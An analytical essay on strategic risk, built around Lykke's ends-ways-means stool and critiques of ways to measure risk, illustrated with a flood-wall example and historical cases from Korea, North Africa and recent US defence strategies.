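# Strategic risk as an imbalance of ends, ways and means, and how strategists restore the balance

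## Lykke's definition of risk as imbalance

American military officers learn to describe any strategy in terms of ends, ways and means. Ends are the outcomes the strategist wants. Means are the resources available, including people, money, equipment, political support and time. Ways are the courses of action by which the strategist uses the means to reach the ends. Arthur F. Lykke Jr., a US Army colonel who began teaching at the Army War College in 1976, illustrated these terms with their best-known image, a stool with ends, ways and means as its three legs. If the legs are of unequal length, the stool tilts, and the angle of the tilt represents the risk in the strategy.

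### The stool

Lykke defined strategy with the equation Strategy = Ends + Ways + Means, which he meant to cover strategy of any kind, including political and economic. In military strategy, the ends are military objectives, such as deterring aggression, protecting lines of communication or restoring lost territory. The ways are "military strategic concepts", such as forward defence or a show of force. The means are forces, weapons, manpower, money and the help of allies. Lykke wanted planners to keep ends, ways and means distinct. Securing access to oil, for example, is a national policy, while a military objective must be something armed forces can do, such as keeping a strait open to ships. Forward defence is a concept, and it becomes part of a strategy only once someone has decided what it is for and which forces will carry it out.

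Lykke counted resources, the third term, as part of strategy, though he expected critics to argue that they only support it. He cited Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who called the size of the forces a vital part of strategy. He also worried that a planner who leaves resources out can produce a fine set of objectives and concepts that no existing army could carry out.

Lykke drew national security sitting on a stool called "military strategy", whose legs are labelled objectives, concepts and resources. A second drawing shows the same stool with uneven legs. If military resources do not fit the concepts or the commitments, Lykke wrote, "we may be in trouble". The angle of tilt "represents risk", which he defined as "the possibility of loss or damage, or of not achieving an objective". He held that officers must work out whether a strategy carries risk, and how much, and tell the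 civilian leaders clearly and forcefully. Soldiers could therefore use the stool in their familiar argument with politicians that the task and the budget do not match.

Lykke's image of the stool began with that kind of shortage. *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)*, a War College podcast (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020), records his account of it. After a year of reading the classics and listening to admirals and generals who each meant something different by "strategy", he dreamed of two stools, one level and the other with its resources leg partly sawn off. He got up at two in the morning and sketched them.

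Lykke's stool is a better guide to strategy than his sum. Webb (2019), in *Rethinking Strategy*, a critical history of the model written at the Army's staff college, points out that a sum still has a value when a term is removed, whereas a strategy with no objective or no resources is useless. A stool likewise falls over when it loses a leg. Lykke may never have meant the plus signs as arithmetic, since a writer in *Military Strategy Magazine* reads the three elements as questions for a student to ask rather than values to plug into an equation.

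Two Army journals rejected Lykke's article in about 1981, so it first reached readers in the War College's 1982 course book, which he edited. According to Webb, Lykke became known as an expert through his testimony to the US Senate in 1987 and publication in *Military Review* in 1989, and American military doctrine now uses ends, ways and means as its working terms without citing him.

### Older versions of the idea

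The idea that aims and efforts must match is much older than Lykke's stool. Clausewitz held in *On War* that the object of the fighting varies with the political object and the circumstances of the war, and his book on war plans includes a chapter on the size of a war's object and the effort it requires. The British writer B. H. Liddell Hart thought that success in strategy depends first of all on calculating and coordinating the end and the means, and added that "an excess may be as harmful as a deficiency". John Collins came closest to Lykke's wording in his primer on grand strategy, where he wrote that discrepancies between ends and available means create risks that planners can rarely quantify.

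These writers used two terms, ends and means, and Clausewitz's "means" covered both the resources and the course of action. Lykke separates the two, which lets a planner notice a failure that comparing only ends and means would hide, in which the aim is clear and the resources are ample but the method is wrong. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration knew it wanted the Soviet missiles out and had the forces it needed, but it argued over the way to do it. The options were a blockade, an air strike, an invasion, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, or doing nothing.

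The origin of the third term, ways, is less clear than Lykke's essay suggests. He credited General Maxwell Taylor, who he said had described strategy in these three parts on a visit to the War College in 1981. Webb searched the college's archive and found no trace of the visit, and in his published books Taylor weighs ends against means without treating ways separately. In the podcast, Lykke said the legs in his dream bore the college's usual terms, objectives, concepts and resources. He said he replaced them with the shorter words ends, ways and means because his father, a teacher, had always told him to make things easy for students.

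### A flood wall

A civilian example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a town wants to protect 1,000 homes from its river. Its engineers propose a flood wall that costs £20,000 for each home behind it, and the town has £12m. The check is one multiplication:

homes to protect × cost per home = money needed

1,000 × £20,000 = £20m

The town is £8m short. At £20,000 a home, its £12m protects 600 homes, which leaves it 400 homes short of its goal. These are the same gap, measured in money or in homes. A gap is a mismatch between any two of ends, ways and means.

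A change to ends, ways or means that reduces the gap is a move, and the town has one of each kind:

- It can cut the ends to 600 homes, which £12m will pay for.
- It can change the ways and build an earth bank at £12,000 a home, which brings the bill for all 1,000 homes down to £12m.
- It can add means by raising another £8m, and build the wall as planned.

It can also mix them. A wall for 300 homes costs £6m and a bank for another 500 costs £6m, so the same £12m protects 800 homes. This cuts the aim by less and uses the cheaper method for some of the town. Most real plans are probably mixtures like this.

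The ends and means legs can't be compared directly, because homes and pounds have no common unit. The way connects them. A planner can't tell whether £12m is enough for 1,000 homes until the engineers estimate the cost per home, here £20,000. The estimated gap is therefore only as reliable as the planner's belief about what the chosen way will cost and deliver. In a flood scheme that belief rests on surveys and builders' quotes, but in a war, or any kind of project that nobody has tried before, it may be close to a guess.

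### What the planner can change, and how soon

The seriousness of a gap between strategy and capabilities depends on how much time there is to close it, and Lykke distinguished two kinds of strategy on this basis. Operational strategies are short-range and rely on existing forces, because commanders will base their contingency plans on these strategies. Force developmental strategies are long-range and start from estimates of future threats and requirements. They may include forces that do not exist yet, because part of their purpose is to call for those forces. In Lykke's account, a mismatch between strategy and capabilities is usual in a long-range strategy but may be disastrous in a short-range one.

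The same imbalance can therefore be a list of work to do or an emergency, depending on how much time there is to correct it. Lykke's example was the Carter Doctrine, the American pledge of 1980 to repel any outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf. The aircraft and ships needed to carry a force there might take years to buy. Ends, ways and means change at different speeds, so a government can announce a new objective in an afternoon but needs far longer to build the forces to match it.

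The town's case works the same way. A levy of £400,000 a year raises the missing £8m in twenty years, so the scheme balances over that period. It does not balance next winter, because some of the 1,000 homes will be unprotected until the last stretch of wall is up. If the council reports only the long-range plan, its report will be accurate but not very useful to residents. Lykke's distinction seems to call for assessing the stool twice, once for what the planners are building towards and once for what they could do if the river rose tomorrow.

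### Two ideas in one sentence

Lykke's sentence about the angle combines a mismatch inside the plan with the chance of loss, damage or a missed objective. A planner can find the mismatch at a desk by comparing the ends, ways and means. War College teaching material later defined strategic risk in the second sense, as the probability of failing to reach a strategic objective at an acceptable cost. By this definition, a town that bankrupts itself to finish the wall has not succeeded. The mismatch and the chance of failure can differ in several ways, as the flood scheme shows, though they are easy to confuse because a plan without enough resources often does fail.

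A council that makes the first move cuts its aim from 1,000 homes to 600. Another council might keep the aim of 1,000, build the same wall for 600 because that is what it can afford, and knowingly leave the rest of the gap open, which strategists call an accepted risk. Only the first council has a level stool, yet 400 families are flooded in either town when the river comes over. Cutting the aim lowers the chance of "not achieving an objective" because the objective is smaller, while the chance of "loss or damage" stays the same. Lykke put both phrases in one definition, but a change of ends can reduce one chance without reducing the other.

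The second move has the opposite weakness. The earth bank balances, since protecting 1,000 homes at £12,000 each comes to £12m. Suppose the wall would hold back everything short of a flood with a 1-in-200 chance in any year, while the bank would hold back only floods short of the 1-in-50 kind. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one overtopping in thirty years is about 14 per cent for the wall and about 45 per cent for the bank. A planner could answer that the stool was never level, because the council had cut its ends by quietly lowering its standard of protection. That is a fair defence, but it works only if the ends included the standard from the start. Webb makes the same complaint in general terms, arguing that balance among the parts of a strategy may be desirable but does not guarantee that the strategy reaches its objective.

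Too much of something also tilts the stool. If the town has £30m, the means leg is far too long, even though the homes are safer than ever. Liddell Hart had reasons to distrust excess, and spare capacity can tempt a government into aims it would not otherwise have chosen. But that danger differs from failing to protect 1,000 homes, and the angle of the tilt does not distinguish the two because it does not show which way the stool leans.

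The planner also knows more about the shortfall than about the river. On the day of the council meeting, the £8m shortfall is a fact, and if the council changes nothing, it will certainly leave 1,000 homes without a wall. No council can know how high the river will rise in the next thirty years, and no amount of money or good planning can remove all of that uncertainty. Calling both of these "risk" uses the same word for a known deficit and an unknown future.

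The stool model is still useful. If risk simply is imbalance, the definition looks wrong, since a balanced plan can have a large chance of failure. On a looser reading, imbalance is one cause of failure and a warning that a planner can see before anything has happened. Lykke's verb, "represents", is consistent with this reading. So are his remarks in Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020), *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)*, where he told his interviewers that he had never meant the model to be the "be-all and end-all" and that he had called the essay *Toward an Understanding of Military Strategy*. But a planner who finds an imbalance still has to say how likely failure is and how serious its consequences would be. Lykke told officers to report the degree of risk but gave them no formula for working it out.

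## How the imbalance is measured

The Australian Army's journal later published an attempt to supply the formula that Lykke left out, *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*. Its author compares the legs of the stool two at a time and adds up the differences:

Θ = |E − M| + |E − W| + |W − M|

E, W and M stand for ends, ways and means, and Θ (theta) is the strategic risk. The vertical bars mean only the size of each difference counts, so a leg that is 3 too long adds as much as one that is 3 too short. When all three legs are equal, the risk is zero.

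### Three kinds of mismatch

The author calls |E − M| aspirational risk, a mismatch between what a commander wants and what the commander has. It is usually over-reach. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 even though, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, they knew they could not win a long war and thought any war would probably last several years. Under-reach is rarer, as in the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, which put abundant forces behind modest aims. The danger in such cases is mission creep, in which the aims grow until they use up the available forces.

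Design risk, |E − W|, is a mismatch between ends and ways. In the Peloponnesian War, the Athenians stayed behind their walls, raided the Spartan coast and waited for Sparta to tire of fighting. The author argues that Athens could win only by beating Sparta on land, which it would not attempt. Menu risk, |W − M|, arises when the chosen ways require more than the available means, as when a diner orders a dish without the money to pay for it. Between the world wars, France promised its eastern allies help that required an army able to attack Germany, but by 1930 it no longer had one.

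These names are probably the most useful part of the article, because each suggests a different remedy. A larger army would have helped France keep its promises, while a larger fleet would only have let Athens carry out more raids. The labels do not predict results, though. Britain won the Falklands campaign of 1982, which the author lists as over-reach alongside Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. The author also separates a "strategic wobble", an imbalance that a strategy survives, from a "strategic collapse", but gives no value of Θ at which one becomes the other.

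### The middle leg cancels out

Suppose a planner scores a strategy's ends at 8, its ways at 5 and its means at 3. The aspirational gap is 5, the design gap is 3 and the menu gap is 2, so their sum, Θ, is 10. If the planner finds a better method and raises the ways score to 7, the design gap falls to 1 and the menu gap rises to 4, so Θ is still 10. With the same ends and means, Θ is 10 for any ways score from 3 to 8.

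To see why, call the longest leg a, the middle leg b and the shortest leg c. The formula then becomes:

(a − c) + (a − b) + (b − c) = 2(a − c)

The middle leg cancels, so Θ is always twice the difference between the longest leg and the shortest. Lykke separated ways from means so that planners could notice a bad method, but in this example improving the method does not lower Θ.

In an endnote, the author acknowledges assuming that the three risks can be added, that they do not interact enough to matter, that they carry equal weight, and that a surplus counts the same as a shortage. Adding the risks and weighting them equally both come from Lykke's equation. The assumption about interaction fails because the largest of the three gaps always equals the sum of the other two (in the example, 5 = 3 + 2), so adding all three counts the same distance twice.

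Unequal weights would make the score depend on the ways again, but the choice of weights would then decide which ways score best before anyone looked at the plan. If design risk counts double, the 8, 5, 3 strategy scores 13, and the score falls to 10 as the ways rise to 8. Each one-point rise in the ways takes 2 off the score by narrowing the design gap and adds only 1 by widening the menu gap, so the best score always comes from matching the ways to the ends, however little money there is.

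### Legs without a common unit

What the 8, the 5 and the 3 measure is also unclear. Ends may be homes or territory, means are money and people, and a method has no natural size. The author never puts numbers on E, W or M.

If planners mark each leg out of ten, the choice of scale affects which strategy looks safer. The 8, 5, 3 strategy scores 10, while one with ends of 4, ways of 6 and means of 8 scores 8 and looks safer. Marking the means out of twenty instead changes nothing about either strategy, but it reverses the ranking. The first becomes 8, 5, 6 and scores 6, while the second becomes 4, 6, 16 and scores 24.

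Θ can mislead even when planners convert ends, ways and means to the same unit, as they can in the flood scheme. The town wants to protect 1,000 homes and has £12m, which covers 600 homes at £20,000 each. Suppose the ground is firm enough for a wall in front of only 900 homes. Measured in homes, the ends are 1,000, the ways 900 and the means 600, and Θ is 800, twice the true shortfall of 400. Θ ignores the middle figure, the ways, which makes sense here because the money runs out before the firm ground does. But if the council cuts its aim to 600 homes, it can meet that aim in full, and Θ is still 600 because the ground would allow 300 more homes than the council aims to protect.

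The shortfall is the number of homes the town wants to protect minus the number it can protect, with any surplus counted as zero. It is 400 before the cut and zero after it. This measure is simpler and better than Θ. Ends, ways and means are not separate quantities, because the council can convert £12m into 600 homes only by using the cost of a particular wall.

The author comes close to this kind of measure when discussing menu risk, with a two-by-two table that compares the means available with the resources a method demands. Menu risk is highest when means are low and demand is high, and there is none when means are high and demand is low. The author places the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944 in the highest-risk category because Germany could not replace its losses. The comparison works because means and demand are both resources. Design risk has no such common unit because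 it depends on cause and effect, such as whether Athenian raids would make Sparta give up.

### A level stool can still tip over

Even with a common unit, a planner can infer little about the chance of success from a score of zero. Legs of 3, 3 and 3 and legs of 8, 8 and 8 both score zero, regardless of the plan or the opponent.

Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in 1980, shows that means can match the task on average and still leave a large risk of failure. The mission needed six working helicopters, and past records put the reliability of each at about 75 per cent, so eight helicopters would supply six on average. If the helicopters fail independently, however, the chance that at least six of the eight complete the mission is only 68 per cent. With ten helicopters it rises to 92 per cent, and with twelve to 99 per cent. Eight set out, and the mission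 ended when only five were fit to continue.

The symmetry assumption makes this worse because the formula counts a surplus as imbalance. A force of twelve helicopters would have nine available on average, three more than the mission needs. The formula therefore rates this force, which has a 99 per cent chance of having enough, as riskier than the force with a 68 per cent chance.

### Scoring factors instead of legs

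For practical use, *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* replaces the formula with a checklist. Planners list the factors that could narrow a gap and judge whether each one is likely, uncertain or unlikely. For aspirational risk, the factors include whether the commander can scale back the objective, take longer over it, borrow from other programmes or recruit allies. A likely factor scores 1, an uncertain one 0 and an unlikely one −1. The author gives an example with ten factors:

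| Total score | Risk |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | almost non-existent |
| 3 to 6 | low |
| −2 to 2 | moderate |
| −6 to −3 | high |
| −10 to −7 | dangerous |

A staff could fill this in quickly and would have to consider options they might have missed. But the total measures how easily planners could shrink the gap, not how large it is. The flood town would get the same score whether it was £1m or £8m short. A neighbouring council that might lend £50,000 counts as much as a national grant of £6m. Five likely factors and five unlikely ones total zero, as do ten uncertain ones, so a well-informed staff and one that knows nothing both report "moderate".

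The score of −1 also looks like a mistake. The author reasons that an unlikely factor means the plan will need more resources or have fewer. But if the town is unlikely to win a grant, its shortfall stays at £8m, so zero would fit that case better.

Donald Neuchterlein's older method for deciding which national interests are vital handles unequal importance better, because analysts can give some factors more weight than others. They rate sixteen factors, eight for the value at stake and eight for cost and risk. Neuchterlein claimed no scientific basis for the method and hoped only that it would make judgements more systematic.

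Any total also depends on honest scores. In the American readiness reports of the 1990s, commanders scored their own units, and staffs combined the scores as the reports moved up the chain of command. Neither the commanders nor their superiors liked to see a unit rated unready.

### Wylie's rule and expected loss

Another approach is to estimate how likely the plan is to fail and how serious the consequences would be, without assessing its parts. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, defines risk as the likelihood of something undesired combined with how much it would matter. Rubel (2015), writing in the *Naval War College Review*, uses this idea to explain the military phrase "calculated risk", in which a commander weighs the odds and consequences of failure, then goes ahead without being sure of success.

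The naval theorist J. C. Wylie had made fun of the same phrase in 1953. An Army witness at that year's budget hearings had apparently been answering hard questions by saying that something was a calculated risk, and nobody knew how to calculate one. Wylie's short spoof, "The Calculation of Risk", supplied the equations. War College teaching material restates his rule with new symbols, where P is the profit if the attempt succeeds, Cf is the cost of an attempt that fails, and S is the probability of success. One goes ahead if:

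P × S > Cf × (1 − S)

If success would bring a gain of 100 and failure a loss of 60, a 40 per cent chance of success gives an expected gain of 40 and an expected loss of 36, so the strategist goes ahead. A 35 per cent chance gives an expected gain of 35 and an expected loss of 39, so the strategist does not. The break-even chance is Cf ÷ (P + Cf), where P is the gain from success and Cf is the loss from failure. Here it is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5 per cent.

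Other parts of the War College version are less reliable. Wylie defines "risk" there as P/Cf and treats any value above 1 as encouraging, so a higher "risk" means a more attractive plan. A plan with a gain of 100 and a failure cost of 60 passes that test even if its chance of success is 5 per cent. A further test requires Cf/Cs to be less than S/(1 − S), where Cs is the cost of an attempt that succeeds. Rearranging the main rule gives the same test with P in place of Cs. As printed, a plan passes more easily if success costs more, which cannot be right. The error may have come from changing the symbols or been part of Wylie's joke.

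The list of symbols also includes Cn, the cost of not making the attempt, which the main rule leaves out. The omission matters whenever doing nothing causes losses, as it does for a town beside a river. If Cn is 10, the plan in the example is worth trying when its chance of success is above 31.25 per cent (50 ÷ 160), instead of 37.5 per cent.

Expected loss can separate plans that the stool treats as equal. Suppose an unprotected home in the flood town floods in one year in ten, a home behind the wall in one year in 200, and a home behind the cheaper earth bank in one year in 50. The council can spend its £12m in several ways:

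| Plan | Homes short of the aim | Homes flooded in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| Wall for 600, aim kept at 1,000 | 400 | 43 |
| Wall for 600, aim cut to 600 | 0 | 43 |
| Wall for 300 and bank for 500, aim cut to 800 | 0 | 31.5 |
| Bank for 1,000, aim kept at 1,000 | 0 | 20 |

The expected loss of 43 homes a year consists of 40 of the 400 unprotected homes and 3 of the 600 behind the wall. Three of these plans leave the stool level, yet their expected losses range from 20 to 43 homes a year. However, the stool gives the council some indication of whether to look for more money or a different method, which the expected loss does not.

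An average also hides the size of the worst case. The bank rarely fails, but when it does, 1,000 homes flood at once. Kreiner, in *Prudence*, reported an attempt by the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group to build a separate measure for "fateful decisions", and presented it as only a first step. Wylie's rule cannot single out such decisions, because multiplying both the gain and the failure cost by a million leaves the break-even chance at 37.5 per cent, even though a council that could absorb a loss of £60 might not recover from a loss of £60m.

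Wylie's one condition for using his rule was that nobody should ever put numbers into it, because they would "blunt the fine edge of judgment". He meant the equations as a joke but probably meant the warning seriously, since he thought much of war too uncertain to calculate. Later analysts took the arithmetic seriously anyway. A 1998 CIA study on protecting assets rates risk by the impact of a loss and its likelihood, which form the right-hand side of Wylie's inequality. The rule has some use even without numbers, because a commander who cannot tell a 30 per cent chance from a 45 per cent one may still know whether failure would do far more harm than success would do good, and therefore whether a low chance of success is tolerable.

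### Bands of probability

Military staffs often express chances in words, each of which covers a range. The US Joint Staff's manual on risk analysis, in its edition of October 2021, uses four:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0–20% |
| Unlikely | 21–50% |
| Likely | 51–80% |
| Very likely | 81–100% |

Neils Abderhalden, a US Air Force officer, criticized this scale in *Risk Hindered Decision Making*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He argued that the bands are so wide that an opponent could improve its position considerably without changing the rating. He also argued that a tiny change in a critical factor should count for more than a shift of 20 or 30 points in a minor one, and that ratings are too vague for the people who receive them to dispute.

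The "likely" band is wide enough that it can include both ventures that are acceptable under Wylie's rule and ventures that are not. With a gain of 100 from success and a loss of 60 from failure, the break-even chance of failure is 62.5 per cent, which falls inside the band. A venture with a 51 per cent chance of failure gains about 18 on average, and one with an 80 per cent chance loses 28, but a staff would describe both as likely to fail.

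Abderhalden also wants assessments to cover a set period, because commanders usually serve for two or three years and have little incentive to act on dangers that build up after they leave. An event with a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and one with a 20 per cent chance are both "highly unlikely" in a given year. If the years are independent, the chances of each happening at least once in five years are about 23 and 67 per cent, which makes the first "unlikely" and the second "likely".

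Wide bands are defensible when a staff cannot tell a 55 per cent chance from a 75 per cent one, because reporting 63 per cent would make a guess look like a measurement. Narrower bands help only when the evidence supports them, and Abderhalden's case is strongest for events that happen often enough for forecasters to check their record. Staffs could address much of his complaint by giving a numerical range and naming the assumption that would change it most.

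A probability, however precise, also doesn't show how much a loss would matter. When Jimmy Doolittle led sixteen B-25 bombers against Tokyo in 1942, he expected to lose nearly all of them. A staff using the Joint Staff's scale would rate that loss "very likely". But American factories built 9,816 B-25s during the war, and Abderhalden considers the loss acceptable in return for changing Japan's strategic thinking.

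Many organisations therefore use a risk matrix, a table of likelihood bands against severity bands. CNA cautions against multiplying the two, because the numbers are only labels for categories. Suppose a matrix has five levels of likelihood and four of severity, each numbered from the lowest up. An almost certain but negligible loss scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the negligible loss ranks higher only because of how the levels are numbered.

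### "Sufficiency" as a name for the gap

A one-word rating can also hide what kind of failure it refers to. In 1999, during the air war over Kosovo, the Pentagon's readiness review considered what would happen if war also broke out in Korea, and rated the risk of not prevailing there as "moderate". The reviewers explained that they still expected American forces to win, but that a counter-offensive would take longer to start and more soldiers might die in the meantime.

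Mazarr (2015), in *Rethinking Risk in Defense*, objected to single verdicts of this kind because they let leaders stop thinking just when they should be discussing the assumptions behind the rating. He found about half a dozen meanings of "risk" in American defence planning, including a gap between ends and means, a threat, and a danger that the strategy itself creates. He proposed using "sufficiency" for the gap, "threats" for threats, and "risk" only for "things that could go wrong through the implementation of alternative strategies". An assessment would then have to cover the reactions of others, second-order effects and the consequences of failure.

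His reason was that the worst disasters he studied, in finance and foreign policy, came from leaders who would not look at where their favoured plan might lead. He cited the Bay of Pigs and the chaos in Iraq after the invasion. Comparing ends with means would not necessarily have exposed those dangers. In the flood town, the sufficiency question is whether £12m pays for the scheme. The risk questions are what happens if the flood bank fails, whether it sends more water to the next town downstream, and whether builders will put new houses behind it because the land seems safe.

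A defender of Lykke can answer that his definition already includes loss and damage as well as missed objectives, and that comparing only ends with means misses a bad method. Athens might have had ample means for its raids, but Lykke's inclusion of ways leads a planner to ask whether raids would bring Sparta to terms. Mazarr could reply that a review of consequences should catch a bad method too. They would then disagree mainly about when in the planning process to ask whether the method will work.

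The stronger answer is that if sufficiency is left to the budget staff, civilian leaders may discuss a strategy's other dangers without hearing that it is underfunded. Shortage is a cause of failure, and Lykke wanted officers to present it to those leaders as a danger. Listing the shortage among the causes of failure in the risk assessment could keep it in front of them, and Mazarr's proposal does not rule that out.

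With that addition, Mazarr's vocabulary seems better for reporting because it separates what planners know, such as the town's £8m shortfall, from what they estimate, such as the chance of a flood. Lykke's comparison is still a sensible first check, since it takes little effort and needs no forecast. For Eagle Claw, eight helicopters would have passed a sufficiency check based on averages. Planners would have had to ask what could go wrong to discover that, at 75 per cent reliability, there was about a one-in-three chance that three or more would break down.

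## Scaling back the ends

Lowering an aim is usually the quickest way to close a gap between ends and means, because a government can do it without buying or building anything. A strategist can choose a smaller objective, allow more time for the same one, pursue several objectives in order of priority, or abandon the objective.

For the flood town, the smaller objective is a wall that protects 600 homes. The council could instead keep its promise to all 1,000 and postpone the completion date. It could rank the homes, protect as many as it can afford and return to the others if more money arrives. Or it could drop the wall and spend the £12m helping people move to higher ground.

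Postponing a goal closes the gap only if the means grow faster than the cost of the task. The town's twenty-year levy covers the missing £8m at today's prices. If building costs rise by 2 per cent a year and the savings earn no interest, the same stretch of wall will cost about £11.9m by then, and the council will still be £3.9m short.

Ranking the ends matters because two cuts of the same size can leave very different risks. Suppose a council wants to protect 1,000 homes from flooding but can wall off only 600. Without the wall, 600 low-lying homes flood one year in ten and 400 homes on a slope flood one year in forty. Any home behind the wall floods one year in 200. If the council walls off the low-lying homes, an average of about 13 homes flood each year. If it walls off the slope and only 200 of the low-lying homes, the average is about 43.

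### Korea, 1950–53

In the Korean War, the United States raised its aim and then lowered it within about eight months. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Two days later the UN Security Council recommended that member states help South Korea repel the attack, which American leaders at first took to mean pushing the invaders back over the 38th parallel, the line between the two states. This aim was limited, but the available means fell far short of it. By August the North Koreans had driven the South Korean and American forces into a pocket around the port of Pusan.

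General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, closed this gap without lowering the aim. Reinforcements gave him more means, and a landing at Inchon on 15 September, far behind the North Korean front, gave him a better way to use them. By the end of the month his troops had retaken Seoul and the North Korean army was falling apart.

MacArthur now had more force than the original aim required. The United States and its allies responded by raising the aim, and on 7 October the UN General Assembly endorsed a unified Korea. On paper this restored the balance between ends and means, since only a beaten army stood between MacArthur and the Chinese border. But the new aim needed more troops than the old one. The peninsula is less than 200 km wide at its narrowest, while the northern border runs for more than 1,000 km, so MacArthur's forces spread out as they advanced.

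Washington's order of 27 September let MacArthur operate in the North only if no large Soviet or Chinese force had entered or was threatening to. On 9 October it told him to carry on even against Chinese troops, as long as he thought he had a reasonable chance of success. In late November about 300,000 Chinese soldiers drove his forces back, and Seoul fell again on 4 January 1951. The aim had not changed since October, but achieving it now required far more force.

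MacArthur wanted to close the new gap by widening the war, with air attacks on China, a naval blockade and Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. President Truman feared a war with the Soviet Union and wanted to keep forces for Europe, so he lowered the aim instead. He dismissed MacArthur in April 1951. In May the National Security Council kept a unified Korea as an ultimate objective, to be pursued by political means. Its current objective became a settlement that left South Korea in control up to roughly the 38th parallel. The council had thus reduced the immediate objective and postponed the larger one. By June the UN forces held a line close to the parallel, so they already had most of what the new aim required.

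The Korean War still lasted two more years, because a settlement needed the other side's agreement. In 1952 American negotiators also added the aim that no prisoner should have to go home against his will. That issue delayed the armistice for more than a year after the two sides had settled most of the other terms.

Stopping at the parallel in October 1950 would probably have spared the UN forces the worst of the winter defeat. But people who favoured going north had a serious argument that a North Korean army left alone could rebuild and attack again. Restoring the border would not have made it secure, and American troops have had to stay in South Korea to maintain the armistice of July 1953.

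### North Africa instead of France

In 1942 the Allies scaled back an aim before trying to achieve it. George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wanted to invade France in 1943, with a smaller emergency landing in 1942 if necessary. Britain would have had to supply most of the troops for the 1942 landing, and its leaders refused because the Allies had too few landing craft and trained divisions. President Roosevelt wanted American soldiers fighting Germans that year, so in July he agreed to land in French North Africa instead. The landings took place in November.

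The Allies still meant to defeat Germany and invade France. They had changed only their next objective and the date of the invasion. A raid on the French port of Dieppe in August suggested that the British were right about the gap, since more than half of the roughly 6,000 men who took part were killed, wounded or captured.

Marshall had warned that the smaller aim, a campaign in North Africa, would rule out an invasion of France in 1943, and the Allies did not land in Normandy until June 1944. A smaller objective can use up the means needed for the larger one, so a strategist who postpones an aim has to estimate how long the substitute will take.

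### Lippmann's solvency and Huntington's list

Walter Lippmann, an American newspaper columnist, applied the same test to a country's whole foreign policy. In his 1943 book *U.S. Foreign Policy*, excerpted on the website Classics of Strategy, he wrote that foreign policy means balancing a nation's commitments against its power, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". A commitment is an obligation abroad that the country may have to go to war to meet. Power is the force needed to prevent such a war or win it, including reinforcements from dependable allies.

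Lippmann compared foreign policy to public finance. Nobody would claim to have a fiscal policy, he argued, without considering spending and income together, yet Americans discussed their war aims and ideals separately from their armaments and allies. The Spectator (1943) summed up his thesis as a charge that American foreign policy had been bankrupt for half a century and needed to become solvent.

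Lippmann's solvency is stricter than a simple balance of ends, ways and means because it also requires a reserve. If the flood town promises to protect 600 homes at an estimated £20,000 each, it commits all of its £12m. If the wall then costs £22,000 a home, the council is £1.2m short. Had it promised to protect 500 homes, it would pay £11m and have £1m left. Promising fewer homes than the estimate allowed lets the council absorb an error in that estimate.

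A country can become solvent without cutting its commitments, and Lippmann did not want the United States to cut its own. According to the Spectator's reviewer, his remedy was an alliance with Britain and Russia.

In 1987 the political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the shortfall its name in an article called "Coping with the Lippmann Gap". As Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington* records, he opened with Lippmann's argument that when commitments exceed power, the result is bitter political division at home. A blog on international relations, IR Folks from Times Past's *The Lippmann Gap* (2014), quotes his six ways to close the gap, which fit Lykke's terms as follows:

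| Huntington's option | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Redefine interests and so reduce commitments | Ends |
| Reduce threats through diplomacy | How much force the ends require |
| Get allies to contribute more | Means |
| Increase the country's own resources | Means |
| Substitute cheaper forms of power | Ways |
| Devise more effective strategies | Ways |

Only the first option scales back the ends. The second leaves the country's interests and forces as they are but makes the interests easier to protect, which doesn't fit under ends, ways or means.

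The blog points out that Huntington left out the option of cutting capabilities and interests together. That saves money, but it closes the gap only if the interests shrink by more than the capabilities. The blog also argues that Huntington worried too much about American defences in 1987. Within a few years the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States had more power than its commitments required. If the government had cut its commitments in 1987 to close the gap, it might have regretted it by 1992.

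### The American strategies of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has presented its recent strategies as a narrowing of American aims. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) dismisses earlier strategies as "laundry lists of wishes" and makes "core national interests" its only focus. It rejects global domination as a goal and says the United States will not impose democracy on other countries. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* in January 2026. The strategy's four priorities are defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and rebuilding the defence industry.

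Some of these are real cuts, especially the rejection of nation-building and wars for regime change. But the White House also listed twelve general aims and five for the rest of the world. One is that no adversary or danger should be able to "hold America at risk", which is hard to reconcile with Russia's nuclear arsenal. The administration wants the United States to be pre-eminent in the Western Hemisphere and to keep outside powers from controlling strategic assets there.

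In Europe, the administration is mostly keeping its aim and shifting the cost to allies. It wants NATO's European members to take primary responsibility for conventional defence, with "critical but more limited" American support. To support this, the Pentagon compares the other NATO members' combined economy of $26 trillion with Russia's $2 trillion. In Huntington's terms this is the third option, a larger contribution from allies, and it works only if they pay.

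An analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, raised this as the main objection. The analyst credited the Pentagon with admitting that resources are limited and that the United States cannot manage several wars alone. But the Pentagon also promised to counter lesser threats and to be able to strike anywhere, which gives allies less reason to spend on defense. It never said what the United States would give up if allies failed to spend. The analyst wanted it to commit to defending Indo-Pacific interests first if that happened.

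That criticism is persuasive because priorities matter only when resources can't cover everything. Ranking regions while promising to defend all of them doesn't settle which ones to give up in a shortage. The administration could reply that naming those regions might invite an attack on them, but its promise to defend them would then be partly a bluff.

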